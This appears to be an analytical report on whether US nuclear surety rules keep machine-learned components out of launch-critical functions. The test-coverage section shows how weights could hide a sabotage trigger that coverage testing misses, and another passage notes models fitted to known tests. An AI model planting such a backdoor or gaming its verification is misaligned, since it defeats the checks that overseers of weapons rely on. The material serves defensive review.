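# Keeping machine learning out of surety-critical nuclear weapon functions

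## Nuclear surety, the path of a launch order, and where machine learning could sit

Nuclear surety is the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. In the United States it covers the locks on a warhead, the guards around it, the screening of the people who handle it and the safety rules its crews follow. The governing instruction, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), requires officials deciding a question of safety, security or control to weigh the effect on the other two. It also requires every weapon system to meet four standards against accidental and unauthorised use.

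Two older demands, known in the field as the always/never rule, underlie the standards. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the usual definitions. Positive control means that the weapons will always work exactly as ordered, and negative control means that nobody can ever use them without explicit authorisation from the President. The demands conflict because every extra lock or code that stops a false order can also fail when the order is genuine, and every shortcut that speeds a genuine order also makes it easier for a false one to get through. Machine learning is usually discussed as a way to meet the "always" demand, by making warning faster or communications harder to break, but most worries about it concern the "never" demand.

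Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has to satisfy both demands. It comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. Its work starts well before an order reaches any weapon. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Hays cites, lists five functions: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, bringing the President and advisers into conference, carrying out presidential orders, and directing the forces.

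### What makes a component "learned"

A learned component's behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer. Suppose a program has to sort radar tracks into missiles and everything else, given each object's speed, altitude and shape. Northrop Grumman was developing software of roughly this kind for the US Space Force in 2024, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (Agahi, 2026). In ordinary software, an engineer might write a rule that classifies a track as a missile if the object passes a certain altitude while moving faster than a certain speed. A reviewer can read that rule, ask where the two numbers came from, and work out what happens at the boundary.

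For a learned version the engineer writes only the form of a calculation, which in a very simple case might be

score = w₁ × speed + w₂ × altitude + w₃ × shape + b

where "shape" is some numerical measure of the object's form. A fitting procedure then adjusts w₁, w₂, w₃ and b until high scores go to the missiles and low scores to the rest, across a collection of past tracks that people have already labelled. Those four numbers are the parameters. With four of them a reviewer can still see what is going on. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, put the count for modern large language models in the billions or trillions, and at that size nobody can simply read the behaviour off the numbers. Fitting the same program to different tracks also changes what it does, although no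 one has edited a line of code.

"Artificial intelligence" is a broader term than machine learning. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs and expert systems as AI, and in that sense AI has been part of nuclear warning for decades. "Deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same output. The primer treats this as a mark of the older, rule-based systems, but a trained network can also be deterministic if engineers freeze its parameters and remove any randomness from its computation. Although that repeatability is useful, the network still relies on parameters fitted to data rather than rules that someone wrote and can defend.

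An advisory system gives information or recommendations to a person and cannot itself issue a command. Whether a system is advisory is separate from whether it is learned, since a hand-written alarm can be advisory and a learned controller can act with no person involved. An engineer can check much of the claim that a system is advisory by tracing its outputs on a wiring diagram, but the diagram does not show how heavily the person at the screen relies on those outputs.

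### One order, from sensor to weapon

Hays follows the American system through an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites would probably detect the heat of the rocket plumes first, and ground radars would then track the missiles. The system requires warning from more than one independent kind of sensor, a principle called dual phenomenology, so that a fault in one instrument is not mistaken for an attack. An intercontinental missile may leave 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a missile from a nearby submarine may leave only a few. Computers have sorted this data from the start, and by the 1970s American warning satellites were already recognising missile plumes automatically. Agahi describes today's system as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the sensor data.

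Learned components have advanced furthest at this first step. Mishra and Reiner report that one, Pathfinder, is in use. They class it as machine learning, and it combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture for NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. The Northrop Grumman software was still in development when it became publicly known. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has only a plan, reported in September 2026, to join satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also describes ideas that are not tied to any programme, such as comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or scanning sensor readings for signs of broken instruments, which have caused false alarms before.

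The main infrared warning satellites are formally certified for nuclear command and control. Hays points out that the military is now fielding larger constellations of mixed quality, some of which may contribute to NC3 without that certification, and he asks how to weigh their reports. Learned fusion software is well suited to merging many uneven sources, so learned components and uncertified inputs seem likely to be introduced together.

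If the warning holds up, officers convene a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. Participants assess the sensor data in the early conferences, confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response in a missile attack conference, and oversee the sending of orders in the last one. The conferences connect the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Hays proposes software that would model paths of escalation and simulate an adversary's reactions in near real time during this step. He also thinks clearer warning data could allow time for longer conferences with more people, though he notes that other experts expect automated aids at this point to raise the risk of miscalculation.

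The decision belongs to the President alone. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase that holds war plans, authentication codes and secure communications. The President can choose from a library of prepared options, or STRATCOM's planners can tailor one to the crisis. The public evidence for AI in this planning comes from Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him saying in October 2024 that the military was developing AI-enabled decision support tools under human direction. A month later he explained the appeal, saying that when a president asks how to carry out an intention, he would like to come back with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. He did not identify the tools or say where in the planning process they would be used.

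To make the choice an order, the President proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". A machine-learning component at this step is purely hypothetical. One example would be a voice-recognition model that verifies the speaker's identity. Such a model would be part of the authentication rather than advisory, unless a person independently made the final check.

The National Military Command Center, working with STRATCOM, then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code that carries the order to the forces. The message goes out over several routes at once, including radio, satellite links and very-low-frequency transmissions from aircraft trailing long antennas, which can reach submerged submarines. At a 2025 symposium covered by TWZ, Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that AI should find the fastest and most secure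 pathway for a message from the decision maker to the "shooter", meaning the bomber, submarine or missile crew. He argued that signals would be going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and that a human operator would not be able to tell which route was safe.

Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop to make sure that the data going out is exactly right. The two positions are hard to reconcile. A person can check the content of a message against the original, but if no operator can judge the routes, a person cannot assess the route they are asked to approve. Although such a router would not write orders or arm weapons, a bad choice of route could delay or lose a genuine order, which is a failure on the "always" side. Hays puts the automatic rerouting of communications in the middle of three levels of risk because it could accidentally cut out key decision makers.

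AI work on cybersecurity for the same NC3 networks is further along, and *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) lists it as an area where the Pentagon is still making progress. Hays adds that the satellites due to replace the current protected communications system by the 2030s have a design that allows for machine learning later. This affects the links that carry launch orders, and a reviewer who looks only at what is installed today would miss it.

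When the message arrives, crews compare it with sealed authenticators that contain time-sensitive codes. Two authorised people must each confirm and act, and the system divides critical knowledge so that no one person knows enough to complete the procedure. Bombers can turn back after takeoff, but a land-based missile cannot be disabled after launch. Most proposed uses of AI around the crews fall outside these actions. Hays mentions training simulators and predictive maintenance, and ranks both as low risk. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wanted a single AI interface to missile maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems.

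The last technical barrier on most American weapons is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that must receive the right code before a crew can arm or launch the weapon. Hays considers in general terms whether machine learning could strengthen authentication or spot anomalies here, and weighs this against the danger that an adversary might corrupt or deceive the software. He also observes that designers meant these locks to slow things down. A tool tuned for speed works against that purpose even when it functions perfectly.

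The evidence of machine learning gets thinner closer to the weapon. A system is in use at the sensors, tools for planners are in development, a general has proposed using it in the message network, and there is only speculation about the locks. This pattern fits Hays's finding that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, and Scharre and Depp's judgement that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to uses such as intelligence analysis and conventional planning. However, secrecy would produce much the same pattern, since the government guards information about locks and codes far more closely than information about radar software.

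### What is public, and what is not

The US surety instruction is public, but for the safety, security and control of nuclear command and control it refers to directive S-5210.81, whose "S" prefix marks it as classified. According to Hays, the directives on certifying NC3 systems are also classified. No unclassified details of modern permissive action links are available. The current edition of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters gives less information about emergency action messages than earlier editions did. Outsiders can therefore reconstruct the sequence of events and the principles, but they cannot inspect the rule that sets which standard each part of the command system must meet.

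Official statements about AI are often too general to place at any step. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported that Adm. Richard Correll, the command's present head, said the Pentagon is modernising NC3 and integrating artificial intelligence, which could describe almost anything above. The terminology is also changing. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that an executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a search of newer American records for the old term will miss documents about ordinary software.

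Other nuclear states publish far less. Mishra and Reiner say that most of them have policies that require human judgement and authorisation. China agreed publicly with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but that pledge does not specify what each component does. Hays expects China and Russia to build increasingly sophisticated AI into their own systems. The American sequence may not hold elsewhere. A British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the Trident submarines, with instructions to follow if all communication fails, so a British order can already be in the captain's safe before any sensor detects anything. Hays finds no public evidence of an American equivalent.

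### The question

A machine-learned track sorter in a warning centre could contribute to a mistaken nuclear attack without being connected to any weapon. If it wrongly colours some tracks red on a screen, an officer could read the screen, the conferences could convene, and a president could give an order that every crew authenticates correctly. The result would be a nuclear attack in response to a false warning. The "never" half of the rule forbids use without presidential authorisation, so under that wording negative control would have held, because the President authorised the attack. The sorter that started the sequence is also not among the components the rule protects.

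One response is that this is correct, because surety concerns the weapon and the path of the order, while bad information is a problem for intelligence and for presidents. The other is that a definition under which such an event counts as a success omits something critical. Hays himself asks how anyone can assure surety once machine learning has a part in data fusion, cueing or decision support. Specialists use "surety-critical" for a function whose failure or misuse could defeat nuclear surety, but they disagree about how far upstream these functions extend. Whether an AI system with no direct connection to the weapon falls outside them depends first on what the written rules count as a critical function, and on which signals, under those rules, trace back to a person.

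## Finding the critical functions and signals

The American rules identify critical functions and signals in three steps. Department-wide standards set out the events that designers must prevent. An Air Force manual lists the functions that could cause those events, and a second manual traces the signals that operate the functions and sets how strictly the software along their path must be checked. Reviewers classify a component by what it could do to a signal, using the same questions for a neural network as for hand-written software or a relay. The two manuals cover Air Force bombers and land-based missiles, but not the Navy's submarines.

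### The four surety standards

The standards took their present form on 17 December 2024, when the Department of Defense reissued its surety instruction. They call for positive measures, meaning the design features, safeguards and procedures that keep a weapon safe, secure and under control. These measures must:

1. prevent a weapon in an accident or incident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield;
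2. prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. prevent those same four actions from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. prevent unauthorised access or unauthorised actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised prearming, arming, launch or release.

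Prearming configures a weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it will start the sequence that ends in detonation. Arming readies it so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system. The instruction uses "prevent" in a weaker sense than ordinary speech does, to mean minimising the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that it will not occur.

Only the fourth standard is substantially new. The older version required "adequate security" and referred readers to a directive on protecting weapons, which an engineer could take to mean fences and guards. The new version covers digital means, which the instruction defines as methods of logical access to information technology, operational technology and their interfaces, including any mechanism that generates, processes, protects, stores or communicates data. It clearly covers an intruder corrupting a program so that it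 sends a false prearming command. However, the glossary still defines "unauthorized access" as close physical proximity to a weapon, so the standard's coverage of digital attacks depends mostly on the word "actions".

On a plain reading, none of the four standards covers the faulty track sorter in the warning centre, because the launch it led to was authorised.

The new wording may not yet bind the people who build the software. Under the instruction, a changed standard takes effect only after the department publishes implementing rules and the services revise theirs, and the older rules stay in force until then. The instruction lists the main implementing manual, DoD Manual 3150.02, as a 2014 document with amendments. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), manual 91-119, lists its last change as August 2022, and a copy online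 in July 2026 still contained the old fourth standard. Manual 91-118, which covers the design of whole weapon systems, also has the old wording in the edition that the Department of the Air Force (2023) amended in February 2023. That edition predates the new standard, so it is not evidence of whether the Air Force has since adopted it. A reviewer basing a finding on "digital means" should first establish which editions are in force.

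### The Energy Department's order

The Department of Energy, which designs and maintains the warheads through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has its own surety rules. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved on 5 August, is stricter than the Pentagon's standards about how many safeguards are enough. Engineers must identify each credible scenario that could lead to an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the weapon's high explosive. Each scenario needs a positive measure that would interrupt the sequence of events, and a second, independent measure that would still interrupt it if the first failed. Measures that work only in combination count as one. The first measure should preferably act as early in the sequence as practical and the second as late as possible. If an operation lacks the second measure but officials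 consider it adequately safe for other reasons, the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security must approve it.

The order also ranks the kinds of measures. Engineers must eliminate a hazard unless that is impossible or impractical. If it is, they should use engineered features, preferably passive rather than active ones. Administrative measures, such as procedures and rules, come last, for cases where engineering is inadequate.

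These rules govern work on nuclear explosives by NNSA and its contractors, but not launch crews, bombers or the communications that carry an order. The ranking was not written with AI in mind, so applying it to machine learning is an argument by analogy.

Suppose the hazard is that a learned component sends or corrupts a prearming command. Elimination would mean leaving the component out of the system. A passive engineered control would be having no wire between the component and the prearming circuit, while an active one would be a filter that blocks any output resembling a command. A rule that an officer must review the output would be an administrative control. On this ranking, a human in the loop is the weakest control, although official statements about AI and nuclear weapons usually put it first. Two officers who rely on the same model's display would also fail the independence requirement,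 because one error could defeat both checks.

The analogy has limits. The ranking depends on engineers being able to list the credible scenarios, which is feasible for a faulty tester or a human error during assembly. Nobody can list in advance all the inputs on which a large learned component will behave badly. If anything, this strengthens the case for elimination, or for a barrier that holds whatever the component outputs. Benefits also play little part in the ranking. A stray electrical current near a warhead has no use, but someone presumably installed the learned component to do something useful, such as finding faults that people miss. Eliminating it could weaken the "always" side of the always/never rule.

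### Six critical functions

Under Air Force rules, a critical function is one that "readies a nuclear weapon for use". Department of the Air Force manual 91-118 lists six: authorisation, prearming, launching, releasing, arming and navigation validation. Navigation validation checks that a guided weapon is heading for an authorised target. If a guided missile cannot validate its navigation, it must inhibit the nuclear yield.

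Under the design criteria, the failure or accidental operation of one component must not authorise the weapon system, or prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. Before authorised nuclear actions begin, the design must also withstand any two independent human errors or unauthorised acts.

For ground-launched missiles, the manual goes further. A launch may occur only through intentional operation of the authorisation and launch control devices, and "no other system or subsystem" may authorise a launch, start the launch sequence, launch the missile or ignite its motors. This rule would exclude a separate AI system that launched missiles, although it was probably meant for stray electronics. It would not clearly exclude a learned component built into one of the permitted devices, so a reviewer has to examine the signals inside those devices to find one.

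Another rule says the weapon system must not contain enough information to generate a launch until an emergency action message arrives, which limits what any component at a missile site could do, however capable or compromised it was. The manual also bars any one operator from transmitting the authorisation or the launch command. A guidance memorandum of September 2023 changed that "or" to "and", which on its face would let one person send either command but not both. Under its own terms, the memorandum lapsed within a year unless the Air Force wrote it into a new edition first. Small differences between editions can therefore change what a reviewer has to check.

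### Seven Critical Signals

In manual 91-119, the Department of the Air Force defines a Critical Signal as an action or transfer of information that intentionally helps to activate a critical function, or to disable one for safety. The signal may be a voltage, a message on a data bus or a call from one program to another. Six of the seven types correspond to the critical functions, and the seventh, the Safing Command, makes a weapon safe again. The table lists them alongside manual 91-118's limits on accidental activation, which apply mostly to normal conditions.

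| Critical Signal | What it does | Upper limit on the probability of accidental activation |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | Directly authorises use of the weapon, for example by entry of a permissive action link code | No figure |
| Prearm, including prearm consent | Gives the first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission | 1 in a million per delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime |
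| Launch | Activates the rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon | 1 in 10 million per missile lifetime for accidental ignition; 1 in a trillion for an inadvertent programmed launch |
| Release | Separates the weapon from an aircraft | 1 in a million per weapon station over the system's lifetime when locked; 1 in 1,000 per unlocking when unlocked |
| Arm | Readies the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system | 1 in 10,000 per prearmed weapon |
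| Navigation Validation | Validates the target location before fuzing, and protects the targeting data | 1 in 1,000 per missile for a false validation |
| Safing Command | Puts the weapon in a state where the final action cannot detonate it | No figure, since it is not a critical function |

Some of these limits are too strict to verify by testing alone. If a component fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p trials without a failure. For the limit of one in a trillion, that means three trillion simulated missile lifetimes. Engineers can meet such limits by combining independent barriers, because their failure probabilities multiply and two barriers at one in a million each would be enough. A learned component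 whose failure rate comes only from testing can contribute little to this calculation.

The manual's definition of software also includes external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect how a weapon system operates. The fitted parameters of a learned component would therefore fall under the same rules as the code that runs them.

### Human intent

Every Critical Signal has to start from human intent, which the Department of the Air Force defines as the action of an authorised person to engage the critical function. The department's manual gives an example of a design to avoid, a system that automatically prearms a weapon unless the operator flips a switch to stop it. This design doesn't require human intent, because the weapon prearms if the operator does nothing.

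The requirements are stricter for proceeding than for stopping. Before software issues the final, irreversible signal to launch or release, it must receive two distinct human affirmations that the operator cannot give by accident. A single human action must be enough to withdraw intent, and the software must then cancel the signals it has already issued. Safing Commands are the exception to the rule about origins because the manual treats human intent as implicit in them, so a machine may send one on its own when it detects a failure.

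The rule allows software to issue the final signal automatically if people have supplied the required intent earlier in the sequence, for instance through prearming and authorisation. A permissive action link code entered before the mission starts does not count towards the two. Manual 91-118 is stricter about aircraft and requires nuclear consent to still be present at the time of release.

The rule also does not depend on why a person acted, which gives designers a clear line they can check. If an officer turns a switch because a model recommended it, the signal still begins with an authorised human action. The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software for the same reason, since the operator establishes intent by entering the targeting data.

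### When a component "impacts" a signal

A Critical Signal can pass through many processors, buses and programs on its way from the person to the weapon, and most of them cannot do anything meaningful to it. Manual 91-119 has two tests for picking out the ones that can. A component "impacts" the signal if it meets either of them:

- It has the designed ability to assign meaning to the signal, so that it can tell, for example, that a string of bits is a command to prearm.
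- It can alter the signal in a way that would wrongly activate a critical function or stop the system from returning to a safe state. This test does not apply if the receiver can verify the signal's integrity and validity, and the receiver should also be able to verify its source.

The Department of the Air Force gives the example of a component that converts an encrypted prearming signal from one digital form to another. The component cannot interpret the data well enough to modify it meaningfully, so it has no safety impact on the signal. Software that impacts a Critical Signal, or that can prevent the transmission of a Safing Command, is "nuclear critical software".

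The word "designed" in the first test works well for ordinary programs, which generally interpret a message only if somebody wrote code to do so, but less well for learned components. A network trained on bus traffic to spot failing equipment might learn to distinguish prearming messages from others because doing so improved its predictions. Nobody would have designed that ability, and possibly nobody would know about it. A cautious reviewer would therefore treat any component that receives the signal in readable form as able to interpret it.

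The two tests also reflect the manual's definition of safety. If the software fails to pass on an operator's command, the manual treats this as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem, because the weapon has done nothing without authorisation. Failing to pass on the withdrawal of a command, however, is a safety problem. A learned component that lost genuine launch commands could therefore pass the impact test and still be disastrous for positive control.

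### The required signal analysis

The office that manages a weapon system has to apply these tests on paper, in what the manual calls a Critical Signal analysis. It must trace every Critical Signal from human intent to the activation of the critical function and show four things:

- the flow of the signal;
- all the components between the person and the function;
- the effect each component could have on the signal;
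- the mechanisms that protect the signal.

The analysis goes into the certification documents for any component in a signal's path and any component that interfaces with one in the path. The second condition covers software that never handles the signal, such as a diagnostic program that reads data from the prearming computer.

The trace starts at the human action, so it omits any model that shapes what an operator sees before acting but has no connection to the path. For components in the trace, the Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch decides which requirements apply and how much verification is needed.

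### Three grades of verification

Manual 91-119 provides three grades of verification. The strictest is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), followed by the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) and then Nuclear Safety Regression Testing. The Department of the Air Force presents the triggers for each grade as guidelines, so the safety branch has some discretion. The main triggers are as follows.

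| Grade | What triggers it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| NSCCA | The component initiates, impacts or validates a Critical Signal; it shares memory or a programmable chip with nuclear critical software that impacts one; or it alone, with no human involvement, is responsible for the weapon system's security | An independent organisation that writes its own tests for sabotage and unintended actions |
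| NSATE | The component passes on Critical Signals or Safing Commands and its software was custom-built for the weapon system; it passes on targeting data within the delivery platform; it supplies navigation information, with some exceptions; or it checks certain safety-related components | An independent organisation that may reuse the developer's test procedures |
| Regression testing | An update affects a component that does not normally impact a signal but interfaces with one that does, or requires nuclear critical software to be rebuilt | Usually the developer |

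NSATE establishes that the software does what the safety requirements call for. NSCCA must show that the software does this and nothing else, which is harder. It also assumes that a defect may be deliberate, and evidence of sabotage goes directly to the safety branch. Regression testing selectively retests the software after a change to check that the change has not disturbed the Critical Signals or the Safing Commands.

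Two independent navigation sources that work on different physical principles may be exempt from NSATE. However, according to the manual, software that combines them into a single answer would most likely need NSCCA, the strictest grade, because an error there would affect Navigation Validation. This trigger is particularly relevant to learned software because data fusion is one of the most common proposed uses of machine learning.

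Under the independence rules for NSCCA and NSATE, the verifying organisation must be separate from the developer technically, managerially and financially, and the two may not belong to the same company. If both are in government, they may not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. The developer may not hire former verifiers onto the same programme for three years or the length of the latest software release cycle, whichever is longer. Verifiers sign nondisclosure agreements and may not give the developer their methods or plans. Their defect reports should not reveal which procedure found the defect. At the end, they should rebuild the software and compare it bit for bit with what the developer delivered.

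Keeping the tests secret matters more when the software is learned. A developer who has seen the test cases can fit a model to them, perhaps without meaning to, and the model will pass without being any safer in use. The manual's rules are a good defence against this, but they are less complete on the verifier's independence from the customer. The weapon system's programme office, which is under pressure to get the system into service, chooses the verifier, subject to the safety branch's approval.

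### Three hypothetical components

A contractor builds a relay for a particular weapon system. The relay receives an encrypted prearming signal over one kind of link and forwards it over another. It does not hold the key, so it cannot interpret the signal and does not meet the first impact test. It could scramble the signal, but the receiver verifies integrity, validity and source and would reject the result, so the relay does not meet the second test either. It therefore has no impact on the signal and does not need NSCCA. It still needs NSATE, because it passes on a Critical Signal and the contractor wrote its software specifically for the weapon system. If the contractor later added a learned component to schedule the traffic, the guidelines would call for at least regression testing.

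The result is less clear if the relay also carries Safing Commands. Encryption protects a command against alteration but can't ensure that it arrives. The manual defines software that can prevent the transmission of a Safing Command as nuclear critical, but its guidelines put custom-built components that pass on Safing Commands under NSATE. The safety branch would have to decide which grade applied. The manual also describes a small separate device that deactivates all critical functions if a regular "keep alive" message stops. A designer could reduce the problem by placing such a device downstream of the relay, so that losing the link would make the weapon safer.

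**A fault-prediction model in shared memory.** A learned model uses temperature and vibration data to predict which parts of an aircraft's weapon electronics will fail. Its developers call it advisory because it only produces maintenance notices. To save hardware, they run it on the same processor as the prearming software, with no partition between the two. The model now needs NSCCA. It doesn't handle the prearming signal, but a fault in it could overwrite the prearming software's memory, and the guidelines apply the strictest grade to anything in the same memory space.

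The developers could move the model to its own processor, or to a properly enforced partition, and let the prearming software send it status data one way. That removes the shared-memory trigger, but there may be another. The model might check the components that make the weapon safe, and it might be able to wrongly report a damaged one as sound. Software that can give such a false pass calls for NSATE wherever it runs, because the crew might not discover that safing doesn't work until they need it. A reviewer therefore has to check what the model's notices are about as well as where it runs.

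**A model that validates an authentication message** decides whether the message is genuine. If the message is an Authorize signal, the guidelines call for NSCCA, because validating a Critical Signal is enough to trigger it, even if the model never creates or changes the signal. A false acceptance could let through a forged signal that no authorised person initiated, which the human-intent rule is meant to prevent.

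Manual 91-119 describes an Authorize signal as entry of the permissive action link or a similar mechanism that directly authorises use of the weapon. A model that checks the code at that point clearly handles such a signal. It is harder to say whether an emergency action message counts as one. The message carries the authority on which the crew acts, but the crew's own later actions may be what directly authorises use of the weapon, and the manual does not settle the point. The voice-recognition model that might one day confirm a president's identity is even further removed from direct authorisation. The manual covers the software of weapon systems, so on its face it would assign that model no verification grade. Any rule that does cover the model is presumably in the classified directives on nuclear command and control.

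## Checking a learned component against the existing software rules

The Department of the Air Force's manual 91-119 does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. Whether it keeps a learned component out of a critical path therefore depends on how its clauses about ordinary code apply to learned parameters. The rules effectively ban a model that keeps adjusting its parameters in service. They make it hard to certify a frozen network, whose parameters engineers fix beforehand, but a small one could satisfy every mandatory coding rule.

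The coding rules apply to software that needs either of the two stricter grades of verification. Program offices may exempt some commercial software that runs essential facility systems, such as software built into a standard component that the facility uses as its maker intended. The office should describe the software and give the reason for exempting it. A learned controller inside an off-the-shelf product could enter a weapons facility under this exemption without meeting the criteria.

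### The clauses, one by one

| Rule in manual 91-119 | Excludes a model that keeps learning? | Excludes a frozen network? |
|---|---|---|
| Data files and external parameters count as software | No, but it brings the parameters under the other rules | No, for the same reason |
| Source code should be intelligible and easy to audit | Arguably | Arguably |
| Software may not modify its own instructions | Only if parameters count as instructions | No |
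| The Air Force may field only the certified configuration | Yes | No |
| Developers must use Ada, C or C++, with the same memory map in every run and no configuration that depends on run time | Probably | No, if engineers convert it to one of these languages |
| Constants must sit in read-only memory | Only if parameters count as constants | No |
| Software that cancels signals or makes a weapon safe may not use random execution | Only if it draws random numbers | Only if it draws random numbers |
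| Software may not try to repair prearming signals or authorisation codes, except by mathematically deterministic error correction | Yes, from this task | Yes, from this task, on the natural reading |

The rule against self-modification refers to "instructions", so it may not rule out a model that keeps learning. A network's instructions make the processor multiply and add numbers, and learning changes those numbers but not the instructions. A developer could argue that the numbers are ordinary variables, which the memory rules allow a program to rewrite.

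The rule on certified configurations gives a reviewer a better argument. The manual suggests comparing the certified software bit for bit with the software the Air Force proposes to field, and its definition of software covers parameters. After its first update in service, the model would no longer match the certified software.

A model that adapts only in working memory and returns to its original parameters at every restart is harder to classify, because its stored copy would always match the certified one. Conventional navigation programs also keep running estimates, such as how far a gyroscope has drifted, and nobody regards those as new software. The ban on configurations that depend on run time would probably cover the learning model, but the manual does not explain how to distinguish a running estimate from a new configuration.

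A frozen network avoids most of these problems. Engineers can write it as a C program with a long table of constants, store the table in read-only memory and load it at the same address every time. The rule on random execution covers only software that cancels a Critical Signal or issues a Safing Command, so if a designer moves those functions to a separate device, the rule does not apply to the rest of the software. The manual separately requires coding standards that mandate deterministic execution, which a frozen network can also meet.

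The main obstacle is the clause on intelligible source code, but it is only a recommendation ("should"), while the rules on languages and self-modification are requirements ("shall"). The clause applies to "all source code, including auto-generated code", so a reviewer can argue that it covers training because training generates code automatically. The developer can answer that the source code is a few lines of readable arithmetic and that the parameters are data. The manual counts data files as software but never calls them source code.

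The clause on repairing codes is clearer about one tempting use, a network trained to restore authorisation codes garbled by a radio link. The manual permits methods such as Reed-Solomon coding, which adds extra symbols calculated from the original message so that the receiver can correct a limited number of errors exactly. A network that guesses the most likely code from past examples does not correct errors this way, even if it makes the same guess every time.

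### Why full test coverage shows so little

The manual also bars unused code. Its preferred check is statement coverage, in which testers run the program and record which lines execute. A line that never runs may be a harmless leftover or a function that somebody has hidden.

Consider a single layer of a neural network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. The program calculates each output much like the track sorter's score, from weighted inputs plus a constant (the bias), and then replaces a negative total with zero:

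yᵢ = max(0, wᵢ,₁x₁ + wᵢ,₂x₂ + … + wᵢ,₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + bᵢ)

A neural network layer with 100 × 100 weights and 100 biases has 10,100 parameters. Its code is a few lines inside two loops, so a single test executes every line and gives 100 per cent coverage. Coverage would be the same if the engineers replaced all the parameters, because the code would not change.

That one test reveals almost nothing about what the layer does, because it shows only one combination of zero and positive outputs. Each output can be either, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations across the layer, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the inputs can take any value, then for almost any choice of weights, every combination has some input that produces it.

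The gap matters most for sabotage. Suppose an attacker wants one output to switch on only when 20 particular yes/no inputs all equal 1. In ordinary code, this would normally take an "if" statement. The line beneath it would stay unexecuted until a test set all 20 inputs to 1, so the coverage report would expose it. In the network layer, the attacker sets the weights on those 20 inputs to 1, the other 80 weights to 0 and the bias to −19.5. The total is then positive only when all 20 inputs equal 1, yet every line of code runs on every input.

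The manual also recommends fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual or random inputs. Random yes/no inputs would trigger this output about once in a million tries. A reviewer might notice such a tidy row of ones and zeros in the weights, but training usually spreads a behaviour over many weights in many layers.

The manual prescribes statement coverage only to find unused code, so a developer misuses the 100 per cent figure by offering it as evidence of safe behaviour. The strictest grade of verification protects much better because it includes the "nothing else" requirement, but testing could not show that a large network meets that requirement, since there are far too many inputs to try. A frozen network that only supplied navigation information might need only the middle grade, which lacks the requirement.

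### The computer and the release process

Two later parts of the manual exclude more than the coding rules do. Chapter 9 bars general-purpose computers, meaning multi-purpose machines from single-board computers to large workstations, from any component that impacts a Critical Signal. The rule therefore excludes any model that needs a server, including the largest language models, but it does not affect a small network on a dedicated embedded processor. The manual suggests general-purpose computers for limited jobs such as test equipment and verifying security credentials. A learned program could run on one for those jobs, subject to whatever verification the job requires.

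Attachment 2 deals with continuous delivery, the practice of releasing software in frequent, largely automated updates that rely on the developer's own tests. The Department of the Air Force forbids it for software that needs either of the stricter grades, because it would bypass the independent verifiers. It may be acceptable for other software in the weapon system if the design meets these conditions:

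- the nuclear critical software processes no input from the continuously delivered software;
- status data flows only outwards, over a physically one-way connection;
- the nuclear critical software sends that data automatically, never in reply to a request;
- the outside software cannot decrypt Critical Signals.

This is close to a complete keep-out rule for a model that its developers retrain and release every few weeks. The model can read the status of the critical software but cannot send anything back. The safety branch can also order new verification of the critical software when enough changes have accumulated around it, even if nobody has changed the software itself.

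However, these conditions depend on how developers release the software, and a learned component does not have to use continuous delivery. A frozen network that went through the ordinary certification process once could still send data to nuclear critical software. None of the rules is absolute either, because a program office that cannot comply with one can seek a deviation, and the safety branch may certify a system with approved deviations.

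### Guidance written for AI

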